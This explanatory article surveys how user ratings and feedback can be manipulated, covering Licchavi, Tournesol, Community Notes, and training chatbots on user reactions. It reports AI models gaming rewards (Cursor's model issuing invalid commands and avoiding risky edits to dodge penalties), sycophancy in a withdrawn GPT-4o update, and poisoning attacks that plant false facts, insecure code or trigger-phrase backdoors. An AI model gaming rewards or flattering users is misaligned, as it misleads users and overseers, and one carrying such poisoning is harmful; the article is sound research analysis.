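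Farhadkhani and colleagues state the same guarantee for users who want to change another user's model, but this appears to need a further condition. Suppose the only two users are the newcomer, whose single answer implies 0.2, and an experienced user who wants the newcomer's setting to be 0.9. Let w and δ_c be 1, and let the misfit be the squared difference from 0.2. If the experienced user reports 0.9, the newcomer's setting is 0.46. A report of 1.5 raises it to 0.59, which is closer to the target. The lie works because the newcomer has given so few answers that the pull on their setting keeps growing noticeably with distance. In a large population, one user can rarely bring the shared setting all the way to their target, so they will seldom be able to overshoot it like this.

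### Large populations and comparisons that mix features

The condition that features separate is hard to meet in a chatbot. The two responses a user chooses between usually differ in several ways, so the user's choice carries information about several weights. A developer could ask about one feature at a time, but would then need to write pairs of responses that differ only in that feature.

Farhadkhani and colleagues offer an approximate guarantee for cases where features interact. When there are many users, one person can move the shared model only slightly, and over such a short distance a simple quadratic formula describes how strongly the other users' answers pull it back. Within that approximation, α depends on how much the strength of this pull differs between directions and on how far those directions are from lining up with the features.

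The resulting limit is never higher than the one El-Mhamdi and colleagues found for the geometric median, and is sometimes lower. In the example with brevity and detail, the geometric median's limit is an α of 0.67, which means honest answers would leave the model at most 1.67 times as far from the target as the best lie would. The ratio for the lie in that example is 1.22.

This argument is incomplete because Farhadkhani and colleagues leave the precise derivation of the quadratic approximation to future work. They also suggest measuring each user's distance from the shared model along directions in which the features no longer interact. Licchavi would then be approximately strategyproof, but they don't yet know how to find suitable directions efficiently for all users. A large population makes any one person's lie matter less, but doesn't by itself guarantee that honesty is that person's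 best strategy.

### The test on tweets

A method that protects against lies must also learn well from honest users, so Farhadkhani and colleagues tested Licchavi on about 20 million tweets that 100 users wrote during the 2016 US presidential election. They took a small language model of about five million parameters and trained its last layer further on these users' tweets. They then measured how often the correct next word in other tweets was among the model's top three predictions.

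Licchavi and the squared penalty improved the shared model by similar amounts. The cap therefore seems to reduce accuracy very little in this task, though a test on one small model isn't enough to show the same for a modern chatbot. The test included no strategic users, so the evidence that a cap resists manipulation comes from the proofs and from the experiment with handwritten digits, which used a closely related penalty.

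Predicting tweets is also an easier problem than settling a dispute about what a shared model should do. The next word in a tweet is a fact, and a user gains little by misreporting it. Users have a stronger incentive to lie when they judge what a chatbot should recommend to others, so the cap could both prevent more manipulation and ignore more strong preferences there.

### What a cap on each account can't prevent

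Licchavi is based on the principle of "one person, one unit-force vote", but the software can only count accounts. Someone with ten accounts can pull the shared model ten times as hard. Licchavi therefore needs proof that each account belongs to a different person, as did the payments in the previous section.

Even with perfect proof of identity, a group of real people can combine their pulls. Suppose 1,000 users have answered so many questions that the shared setting is practically a median. If 510 of them want 0 and 490 want 1, the setting is close to 0. Another 21 users who want 1 would move it close to 1. Licchavi caps the force of each user's pull, but how far the setting moves depends on what everyone else wants, so a small group can decide the result when the community is this evenly divided.

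No other way of combining the answers would fully solve this. In their paper on poisoned data, Farhadkhani and colleagues show that if F of N users are hostile, no method can guarantee a shared model closer to the honest users' average than

F/(N − F) × (largest disagreement between honest users)

With 20 hostile users out of 100, the limit on manipulation is a quarter of the largest disagreement between honest users. Once half the users are hostile, no method can guarantee any limit. Hostile users have more room to manipulate the system when honest users disagree more with each other, so controversial subjects are the hardest to protect.

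The cap also applies to each feature separately, so a user can pull with full force on every feature at once. Their combined pull grows with the number of features, and with 32 features it can be up to √32, or about 5.7, times the pull on one. The cap is the same for everyone, but someone with strong views on all 32 features can pull much harder overall than someone who cares about two.

A more basic problem is that the proofs require the misfit to be convex, which is generally not true for large neural networks. Convexity means that a model partway between two others never has a larger misfit than the weighted average of theirs. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, also changes a network's parameters without changing its answers, so the distance between a user's preferred network and the shared one has no clear meaning.

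The theory still applies if a developer freezes most of the network and trains only the last layer. PReF's user weights fit this description, and the proofs cover logistic regression, which PReF uses to learn those weights. A developer could therefore use Licchavi to set the default weights for new users. Licchavi would not protect the features while they are being trained.

### Tournesol: capped influence in public use

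Tournesol is a public website on which volunteers judge which YouTube videos deserve a wide audience. The paper that introduced it, *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021), describes a scoring system that roughly combines the Bradley–Terry model with Licchavi. The paper's lead author, Lê-Nguyên Hoang, also helped design Licchavi.

On Tournesol, a contributor picks two videos and moves a slider between them to show how much more widely platforms should recommend one than the other. The contributor can also compare the videos on nine other qualities, such as reliability and clarity, and say how confident they are. From these comparisons, Tournesol calculates the contributor's own scores and global scores for everyone. Most contributors who misreport would presumably do so to change the global scores, because these determine what the site recommends to other people.

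Anyone can download the comparisons that contributors choose to make public. This helps outsiders check the scores, but it also shows a strategic contributor what others have reported. Licchavi's guarantees already assume a strategic user who knows everything. Contributors can keep their comparisons private, for example to avoid political pressure. Private comparisons still affect the global scores, which makes manipulation harder for outsiders to detect.

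At its launch, Tournesol relied mainly on email addresses to keep out fake accounts. It trusted addresses from organizations such as the World Health Organization, where one person probably can't create many accounts, but not ordinary Gmail addresses. Hoang and colleagues acknowledged that this excluded most potential contributors and still couldn't rule out fake accounts. They therefore let members vouch that another account belongs to a real person with no other account. Each verified member has limited vouching power.

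Tournesol has since moved to a software package called Solidago. Solidago first gives each account voting rights based on its email domain and on who vouches for it. It then turns each contributor's comparisons into scores, puts everyone's scores on a common scale and combines them. The common scale matters because each person compares only a few videos, and a strict reviewer's scores mean something different from a lenient one's.

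The rescaling is based on Mehestan, a method from *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022). Mehestan limits how far any one contributor can move a video's score, whereas Licchavi limits only each contributor's pull. Mehestan's limit protects videos on which contributors are evenly divided, but makes scores respond more slowly. Under a simple rule of this kind, a video starts at 0 and each contributor can move its score by at most 0.1. If everyone agrees that the video deserves a 1, ten people have to vote before it gets there. With a limit of 0.01, it takes a hundred. *Robust Sparse Voting* proves that Mehestan involves the same trade-off, which is awkward for a volunteer project where many videos have few votes.

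Tournesol's researchers have also studied a more basic way honesty can backfire. If someone says they prefer video A to video B, A's score should rise and B's should fall. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) calls this property monotonicity and points out that many widely used systems, including large language models, lack it.

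The problem arises when a system uses features to score items that nobody has compared. Suppose videos A, B and C score 1, 2 and 0 on technical detail. When a user says they prefer A to B, the system changes its weight on detail from 0.1 to −0.1. A now ranks above B, but its own score has dropped from 0.1 to −0.1, which puts it below C. A user who wants A to score highly and stay ahead of C would have done better to say nothing, or even to claim that they prefer B.

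Tournesol's researchers had already proved that a scoring method was monotone, but that method can't score videos that nobody has compared. Fageot and colleagues extend it to score these videos and identify conditions on the features that keep it monotone. In their experiments, the extended method was more accurate, especially with little data, but monotonicity was far from guaranteed.

Tournesol is still in use, and its browser extension, last updated in May 2026, adds the site's recommendations to YouTube's home page, even for people without a Tournesol account. Capped influence can therefore work in a public service. It is still unclear whether capping influence makes contributors more honest, because the published evidence mostly concerns the accuracy and mathematical properties of the scores. Tournesol's volunteers may also be unusually committed to honest ratings, in which case their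 behaviour would be a poor guide to what happens when companies or political groups have more to gain.

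## User ratings that change a chatbot for everyone

Tournesol's volunteers know that their comparisons affect what other people see. Someone who presses thumbs-up in a chatbot may only mean that they liked the reply, but companies also use these ratings to train the model everyone uses. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on such ratings, then withdrew it within days because it was too flattering.

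### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The update changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and reached all users by April 25. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

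OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score a response for qualities such as correctness, safety and how much users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank response 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while the ratings signal scores them 0.4 and 0.8. If the ratings have 10% of the total weight, the frank response scores higher, 0.67 to 0.53. If they have 40%, the flattering one scores higher, 0.62 to 0.58.

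The update also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks the combination may have caused the problem. The company had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI didn't report retraining the model without the user ratings, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

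User feedback had probably helped cause the flattery, and it also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. OpenAI first tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between pairs of responses and how they used the product. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release.

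The episode shows that pooled ratings can help change a model for hundreds of millions of people, including those who never rate anything. It is not evidence of deliberate manipulation, since OpenAI described no coordinated campaign and the ratings may all have been sincere. The ratings pushed the model towards something that many raters liked, which is much easier than pushing it towards a goal that only a small group shares. A strategyproof procedure wouldn't have prevented the problem, because it only removes reasons to lie.

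### Why sincere ratings favour agreement

People often say they want a truthful assistant but may not enjoy using one. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave each of 398 people one of four versions of the same chatbot. About half discussed policy questions with it, and the others asked it for feedback on emails they had written. One version had instructions to put accuracy above agreement, another to be mildly agreeable, and a third to be strongly agreeable. The fourth had no special instructions.

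In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly disputed the chatbot's answers. The version told to be accurate scored 81.9%, the one without special instructions 59.6% and the most agreeable one 8.7%. Yet participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The quality of their finished emails didn't differ detectably between versions.

The agreeable versions did not get significantly better ratings than the one without instructions, so this result explains why ratings might discourage frankness but not why they would make an ordinary chatbot more flattering. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found a clearer preference for flattery. In one of its experiments, 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked one to continue with. The flattering one got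 54.6% of the choices, compared with a third in an even split. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. The results may differ because these participants could compare the chatbots directly, whereas Naveed and Fain's participants each used only one.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to make judgements or take actions that didn't reflect their own values. The most common severe risk, distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

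Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some people may really want to defer to an assistant. Still, a rating mostly records how a response felt at the time. A user who later regrets sending a message Claude wrote for them has usually rated the conversation already, if they rated it at all.

### An experiment with heart reactions

OpenAI changed several things at once, but Meta has tested the effect of user reactions more directly. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can add a heart to a response. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which responses would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to this prediction, with the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. Real users sent each version at least a million prompts.

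| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful, but it also learned to say goodbye, because users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. No user had asked for these changes, which resulted from a coincidence in when people react.

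About 0.1% of responses received a heart at the start, and a 28% increase raised this to only 0.128%. Hearts on this small fraction of responses were enough to change the chatbot's tone for everyone.

A strategic user might also be able to exploit this, though Han and colleagues did not test it. They selected their training examples so that 10% had a heart, about a hundred times the natural rate of roughly one in a thousand. Someone who added a heart to every response would therefore supply about a thousand times as many positive examples per message as a typical user. Limiting how many reactions count from each account would reduce this advantage.

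### Praise for responses that break the rules

Sincere ratings can also weaken a model's safety. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of chat logs, WildChat and LMSYS. They looked for feedback in users' follow-up messages, such as "Great job!", rather than in button presses. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than randomly chosen ones.

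When Liu and colleagues read examples, they found that users tended to praise the model for answering inappropriate requests instead of refusing. In LMSYS, where people go to compare chatbots, many of the praised exchanges were attempts to get around the model's safety rules. The researchers don't say how many. They also used another language model to find the feedback, and it distinguished praise, complaints and other messages correctly only 55% of the time when checked against hand-labelled conversations. Their evidence shows that such praise exists but gives no reliable estimate of how common it is.

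Some users gave this praise to get the model to continue with a harmful task. They were trying to influence its next response to them, not its responses to other people. Their praise affects other people only if a developer later trains on it. A developer who treats all praise as a sign of quality would then reward the model for breaking its rules.

Han and colleagues found a similar problem at Meta. Their reward model sometimes scored appropriate refusals too low because users seldom give refusals a heart. In the chat logs, by contrast, refusals were no more common before complaints than before other messages. Both findings can hold because Meta's reward model counted every response without a heart as a negative example, so even a refusal that a user accepted without complaint could teach the model not to refuse.

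Filtering out unsafe examples helped only slightly, so Han and colleagues left them in the data and relied on a separate safety score. Expert annotators provided the data for that score, so users' heart reactions could not change what counted as safe. But the score was only one of several weighted goals and did not guarantee a minimum level of safety, and safety declined somewhat in both versions trained on heart reactions.

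### Teaching a model something false

None of these users was trying to change the shared model. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by MIT researchers, simulates an attacker who tries to. Like any ordinary user, the attacker can write prompts and rate the responses, but cannot write the responses or edit the training data.

The attack exploits the randomness in a chatbot's responses. The attacker writes prompts that can lead the model to produce either a true statement or a false one, then gives the false one a thumbs-up and the true one a thumbs-down. Training on these ratings makes the model more likely to produce the false statement, and the change can carry over to ordinary questions on the same subject.

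The main experiments used a training method called KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), which learns from individual ratings and doesn't need comparisons. For each rated response it reduces

1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

Here f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and β is a constant. r is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's new probability to its original probability, and z measures how far the model has drifted from the original overall. A thumbs-up therefore raises r and a thumbs-down lowers it.

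The formula helps explain why the attacker needs an uncertain model. If the model gives the false statement every time, the statement's probability cannot rise and r cannot go above zero. If the model gives it once in a thousand attempts, the attacker will rarely have a chance to reward it. A probability near one half avoids both problems. In tests of the prompts, the attacker's statement appeared in 47% of responses from Qwen 2.5-7B, 68% from Zephyr-7B-beta and 43% from GPT-5, which the researchers did not later train.

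Hillel and colleagues first measured the effect of false ratings when an attacker can add examples directly to the training data, which ordinary users can't do. They trained Zephyr on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. The model then chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

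The results for an attacker with only a user's powers were weaker. These experiments again used 2,000 examples with 200 poisoned ones.

| What the attacker promoted | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open-ended answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 5% | 51% or 65% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | Not given | 53% | 60% |

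The figure for the invented animal was 65% when the attacker's prompts included the question the attack was meant to affect, and 51% when they didn't. TinyMMLU scores stayed around 60% for the animal and 70% for the code, and rose by about 2% for the financial news, so a developer who checked only general ability would not have noticed the attacks.

The multiple-choice questions had two options, so a model that guessed would pick the false one half the time. A result of 51% therefore means the attack reduced the model to guessing whether the animal existed, but didn't make it favor the false answer. The results of 65% and 80.7% are stronger evidence that the model learned false information, although it was wrong about the financial news a third of the time before the attack.

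The attack mostly failed to plant false facts when the model was asked open-ended questions, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. With datasets of up to 5,000 examples, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave the false claim 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues expect that with still more poisoned ratings, the attack would work as well on open-ended questions as it did in their other tests, but this one result is weak evidence for that.

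Insecure code is the more worrying case. After only 200 poisoned examples, the model left out a basic security check in 60% of its open-ended solutions. The researchers suggest it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact. A user could also overlook a missing security check more easily than a claim about a made-up animal.

Hillel and colleagues also used DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which learns from pairs of responses, to repeat their experiment on invented animals. They describe the effect as comparable, but report only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers. The weakness therefore isn't unique to KTO, but these results suggest that a developer's choice of training method can make the attack much less effective.

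### Does the number of false ratings matter, or their share?

A real service would be harder to attack in several ways. Zephyr and Qwen have about seven billion parameters each, which is small for a chatbot. The simulated developer didn't filter the ratings or combine them with other reward signals, as OpenAI and Meta do. Few attackers could supply a tenth of the ratings on a popular service, because in a dataset of a million that would mean 100,000 false ratings from many coordinated accounts. If 200 were enough whatever the size of the dataset, one patient person could supply them.

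Hillel and colleagues found some evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their proportion of the data. When they mixed 100 poisoned examples about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false claim 73% of the time. They think this is because ordinary ratings mostly concern other subjects. A thumbs-up for a poem doesn't teach the model anything about share prices, so adding more such ratings does little to cancel the false ones.

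In a larger study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in other kinds of training. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to predict text, and hid documents in the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. Adding 250 of these documents worked on every size of model, while 100 did not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its data.

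Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model on examples of good responses. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. But they did not study training on ratings, and their attacker wrote the poisoned text, which is closer to the direct access in *LLM Hypnosis* than to what an ordinary user can do. They also didn't test whether the effect of poisoned documents would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

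An attack's success probably also depends on its subject. A secret phrase rarely appears in ordinary text, so training on clean data does little to undo what the attacker taught the model. But many people ask a popular chatbot about the stock market, and some of them will give a false answer a thumbs-down. These ratings would counteract the attacker's, as honest reports do when a system takes a median. Obscure subjects are therefore likely to be the easiest targets, because few other users give feedback on them. Neither study tested this by including honest ratings that contradicted the attack on the same question.

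The most diluted test on ratings had one poisoned example for every hundred ordinary ones. An attack with 100 false ratings among a million would be 100 times more diluted, and nobody has shown that it would still work. The attacker's small share is not enough reason to dismiss the risk, but neither can we assume that 200 ratings could change ChatGPT.

### What developers do with ratings

Some developers have stopped training directly on user reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 successive models for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built models to predict hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback and whether the user would continue the conversation. They concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct goal for reinforcement learning.

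Their reasons concern the habits of ordinary users, not attackers. People seldom give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even a useful one, because they wait for the final answer. Training on thumbs-up would therefore favour long answers over questions. People also tend to react at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, and Nie and colleagues link this to the flattery in ChatGPT. Reactions also vary by activity, so a model can predict them by recognizing, for example, a romantic role play, without judging how good the response is. A user who is already happy with the conversation may also reward a poor reply.

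Meta's developers used two reward models to compare its chatbot characters' responses, one trained on conversations with real users and the other on internal tests. Version 12's responses scored higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on the real-user model, but only 43.7% on the internal one. When Meta released version 12, use of the characters fell by 2.9%. The developers therefore now treat an unusually high score, or a wide gap between the two models, as a warning.

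Meta still makes limited use of some user reactions. It generates several responses to a prompt, ranks them and trains the next model on the best one. The ranking is based mainly on a score from trained annotators' comparisons, but it also includes predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. User reactions can help decide between good responses, but a response that appeals only to users is less likely to rank first.

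Some of Meta's other precautions might also hinder an attacker, although that isn't their purpose. When Meta selects conversations for training, it removes prompts that are very similar to one another and lets no single character supply more than 3% of the conversations. The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* uses many similar prompts, so removing similar prompts could eliminate most of them if Meta applied this step to the rated examples. The 3% limit applies to each character rather than each user, so unlike Licchavi, it doesn't cap a user's influence.

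Other companies continue to train directly on what users do. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the makers of the coding tool Cursor turned users' responses into rewards and released a new version of their model as often as every five hours. In a test with real users, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

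The model also learned to exploit flaws in its training. At first, the developers discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue one when it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed both problems and changed the rewards. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users, who want working code and notice when they don't get it.

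That argument is convincing for honest programmers, because keeping an edit is better evidence of quality than pressing a heart. It is less convincing for someone who wants the model to write insecure code, since they could keep insecure edits in a project that nobody uses and the model would receive the same reward as for a good edit. The developers test each new version for lost ability before releasing it, but the poisoned models in *LLM Hypnosis* kept their general abilities. To catch such an attack, the developers would need to test for the specific flaw or notice that a few accounts caused the change.

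## Community Notes: coordinated raters and shared hidden factors

To keep a few accounts from steering a model, a developer might count support only when it comes from people who usually disagree. Community Notes, which adds user-written corrections to posts on X, works this way. Contributors propose notes and rate each other's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if contributors with different viewpoints find it helpful, and Meta uses the same core method.

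Like the personalized reward models described earlier, Community Notes learns hidden numbers for people and items from a large, mostly empty table of ratings. X publishes the code and ratings, so researchers can study manipulation of Community Notes in far more detail than manipulation of a chatbot whose ratings are private.

### Why support from one side is not enough

The core method is matrix factorization, which approximates a large table with a few numbers for each row and column. Community Notes predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

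predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Ratings are 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The global mean μ is the general level of ratings. The user intercept i_u is high for generous raters, and the note intercept i_n is high for notes that people like regardless of their own viewpoint. The user factor f_u and note factor f_n place users and notes on a single scale, which usually corresponds to political orientation. If both factors have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating.

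The algorithm finds the numbers that best reproduce the ratings, with a penalty on large values. The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors (0.15 against 0.03), so the algorithm attributes support to a shared viewpoint when it can. The main requirement for publication is a note intercept of at least 0.40.

For example, suppose ten people rate a note, and μ and every user intercept are 0.17. For each helpful rating, the model then fits the note's intercept and factor to the remaining 1 − 0.17 − 0.17 = 0.66. The table shows the result when the users' factors are fixed at −0.5 or 0.5 and the penalties grow in proportion to the number of ratings.

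| Ratings | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ten helpful from −0.5 | 0.28 | −0.69 |
| Five helpful from −0.5, five not helpful from 0.5 | 0.14 | −0.89 |
| Nine helpful from −0.5, one helpful from 0.5 | 0.49 | −0.24 |
| Five helpful from each side | 0.57 | 0 |

The first note has unanimous support but fails because the algorithm attributes more than half of that support to a shared viewpoint. Extra raters at −0.5 would not help. X's version keeps the penalties fixed as ratings accumulate, but the intercept in this example still could not exceed about 0.29.

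The third row shows why people might misreport. If nine people at −0.5 have rated a note helpful and a tenth person at −0.5 does the same, the intercept stays at 0.28. If the tenth person is at 0.5 instead, it rises to 0.49. A contributor who wants to help one side's notes therefore has more influence if the algorithm places them on the other side.

Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that the penalty has the same effect as starting every note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. If a note's ratings average 0.6 after the algorithm removes the effects of viewpoint and generosity, its intercept is 0.32 after 10 ratings and 0.41 after 20. This makes it harder for a handful of accounts to publish a note, but it also delays good notes. Among about 530,000 unpublished notes that met the other main conditions, a third would have passed with enough additional ratings like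 those they already had.

### Faking agreement between people who differ

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a coordinated group could fake this kind of agreement. Four of its seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and the lead author is a former intern there. The study used X's public data up to January 2025, which contained 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. Of those ratings, 59.7% were "helpful", but only 7.9% of the notes had reached helpful status.

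The attack is possible because the algorithm estimates a user's viewpoint only from that user's past ratings. Someone who controls several accounts can use some to rate notes as a person on one side would, and others to rate them as a person on the opposite side would. If all the accounts then rate the same note as helpful, the algorithm counts this as agreement between people with different viewpoints.

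To test this, the researchers added 100 simulated accounts to a copy of the data and tried to spread them evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, a range that includes most real users. After each account had rated 100 existing notes, the accounts covered the range from −0.4 to 0.4.

Selvam and colleagues then calculated how many extra ratings would push recent notes past the threshold. The table shows the share of notes that needed fewer than 10. The middle column covers accounts limited to the positions in the simulation, and the last column covers accounts that can reach the full range of real users' positions.

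| Note's intercept before the attack | Accounts from −0.4 to 0.4 | Accounts from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all unpublished) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's main result is that up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes could pass with fewer than 10 ratings. For the positions the simulated accounts actually reached, the figure is 7.0%. Notes just below the threshold were the easiest to push over it, and the lowest-scoring notes were safe from an attack of this size.

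"Lower-quality" here means only that the algorithm gave a note a low intercept. Some of these notes may be accurate but have too few ratings, so the figures don't measure how many false notes an attacker could publish.

### When "not helpful" raises a score

Selvam and colleagues also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's intercept. If the users' numbers are fixed, scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line to its ratings, plotted against the raters' factors. The slope is the note factor, and the height at zero is the note intercept. The score therefore depends on the rating predicted for a neutral rater, even if no neutral person has rated the note.

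Suppose again that ten people at −0.5 call a note helpful, which gives an intercept of 0.28. An eleventh person at −1 then calls it not helpful. The line now has to be low at −1 and high at −0.5, so it slopes up to the right and the intercept rises to 0.50. If the eleventh person had called the note helpful, the intercept would have risen only to 0.33.

This can happen only when the existing raters are close together on one side and the new rater is further out on the same side. Selvam and colleagues say it is rarely the best way to raise a score. The note in the example also couldn't be published on X, because X requires several helpful ratings from each side.

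But the example shows that the algorithm lacks monotonicity, the property Tournesol's researchers wanted for their scores. Laprevotte describes a more ordinary failure, in which a mildly favourable rating can lower a note's score by pulling down its average. So an honest contributor can't be sure that a rating will move the score in the intended direction.

### What the attack costs, and what a random sample adds

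Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of manipulating one note as

analysis cost + (ratings needed × accounts per rating × cost per account) + (ratings needed × cost per rating)

They estimate that the analysis costs about zero because the data are public. An eligible account needs a verified phone number, which costs about $3 a month, and each rating takes about 5 cents' worth of time. If each account can rate any note, 10 ratings from 10 accounts cost 10 × $3 + 10 × $0.05, or $30.50.

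This estimate is probably too low for a first attack. It leaves out the ratings that establish each account's position, which would add $50 if ten accounts each rated 100 notes. It also counts only one month's phone bill, although accounts must be at least six months old to rate. Reusing the accounts would spread these costs over many notes but also make the group easier to detect.

The estimate is most useful for comparing defences. Raising the threshold or requiring more ratings would force an attacker to use more accounts, but would also delay good notes. Stricter identity checks would make accounts more expensive, but would exclude some honest contributors.

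Selvam and colleagues preferred a defence that takes away the attacker's choice of which notes to rate. X asks some contributors to rate particular notes and also lets everyone rate whatever they like. A population-sample filter recalculates a note's intercept from only the ratings X asked for. If the result differs too much from the ordinary intercept, X doesn't show the note as helpful. If X asked a random 1% of users about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number into the sample, which would raise the estimated cost to about $3,000.

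X deployed this filter before the paper appeared. A well-funded campaign could still afford $3,000, but it would also have to run about 1,000 accounts without attracting attention. The filter needs enough requested ratings, and many notes have few. Laprevotte compared two alternative rules for publishing more notes. Each would add about 11,500 notes that the other would not, but only 5.5% of one set and 28.8% of the other had enough requested ratings to be graded.

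The study tested only matrix factorization, without X's other defences, so its percentages measure a weakness in the core algorithm rather than success rates against X. X looks for accounts that often rate the same notes in the same way, and can discard their ratings. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. Once a note is published, it attracts new raters, who may vote it down. The requirement for helpful ratings from both sides offers less protection, because the fake accounts are already spread across both sides. But the researchers used a shortcut to search for the best ratings, so a more thorough search might find that fewer ratings are enough.

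### Taking notes down

Suppressing a published note seems easier than promoting an unpublished one. Laprevotte simulated attacks on 10,000 notes of each kind, using a reconstruction of X's core algorithm. The table shows the share of notes whose status changed when the attacker controlled accounts with an established rating history.

| Accounts used (at most) | Unpublished notes promoted | Published notes suppressed |
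|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 24.4% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 66.4% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 82.9% |
| 20 | 66.5% | 92.6% |

A likely reason is that many published notes only just pass the 0.40 threshold. In Laprevotte's reconstruction, their median intercept was 0.416, so a small drop was often enough to put a note below it. The reconstruction matched X's decisions only moderately well and left out several defences. For example, X sometimes lets a published note fall slightly below the threshold before removing it.

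Laprevotte proposes an additional rule that publishes a note if the evidence for it is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for five notes that X has already published. The note must still qualify after one additional strongly negative rating. If X used this rule alongside its own, one established account could suppress 5.6% of published notes instead of 24.4%. But five accounts could promote 17.7% of unpublished notes instead of 4.0%, because a note would have two ways to qualify.

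Some people organize raters to try to suppress notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers whose operator asked them to rate a note "not helpful". The note, which corrected a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy, had already reached helpful status and lost it after about a day. Researchers found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and one other. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change, and some subscribers may have sincerely disliked the note.

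Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied suppression on a larger scale in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. They ran X's open-source algorithm on simulated data with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings. Because they had created the notes, they knew which ones were truly helpful. A coordinated minority of raters gave low ratings to helpful notes that favoured the side they opposed, and rated all other notes honestly.

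When this minority reached about 20% of raters, the algorithm stopped publishing any truly helpful notes on the targeted side. Notes on the other side were unaffected. A smaller minority was enough if honest raters were polarized or mostly rated notes from one side. Depending on these conditions, it took 5% to 19% of raters to suppress 90% of the targeted notes. Even with no attackers, the algorithm failed to publish 30% to 40% of helpful notes.

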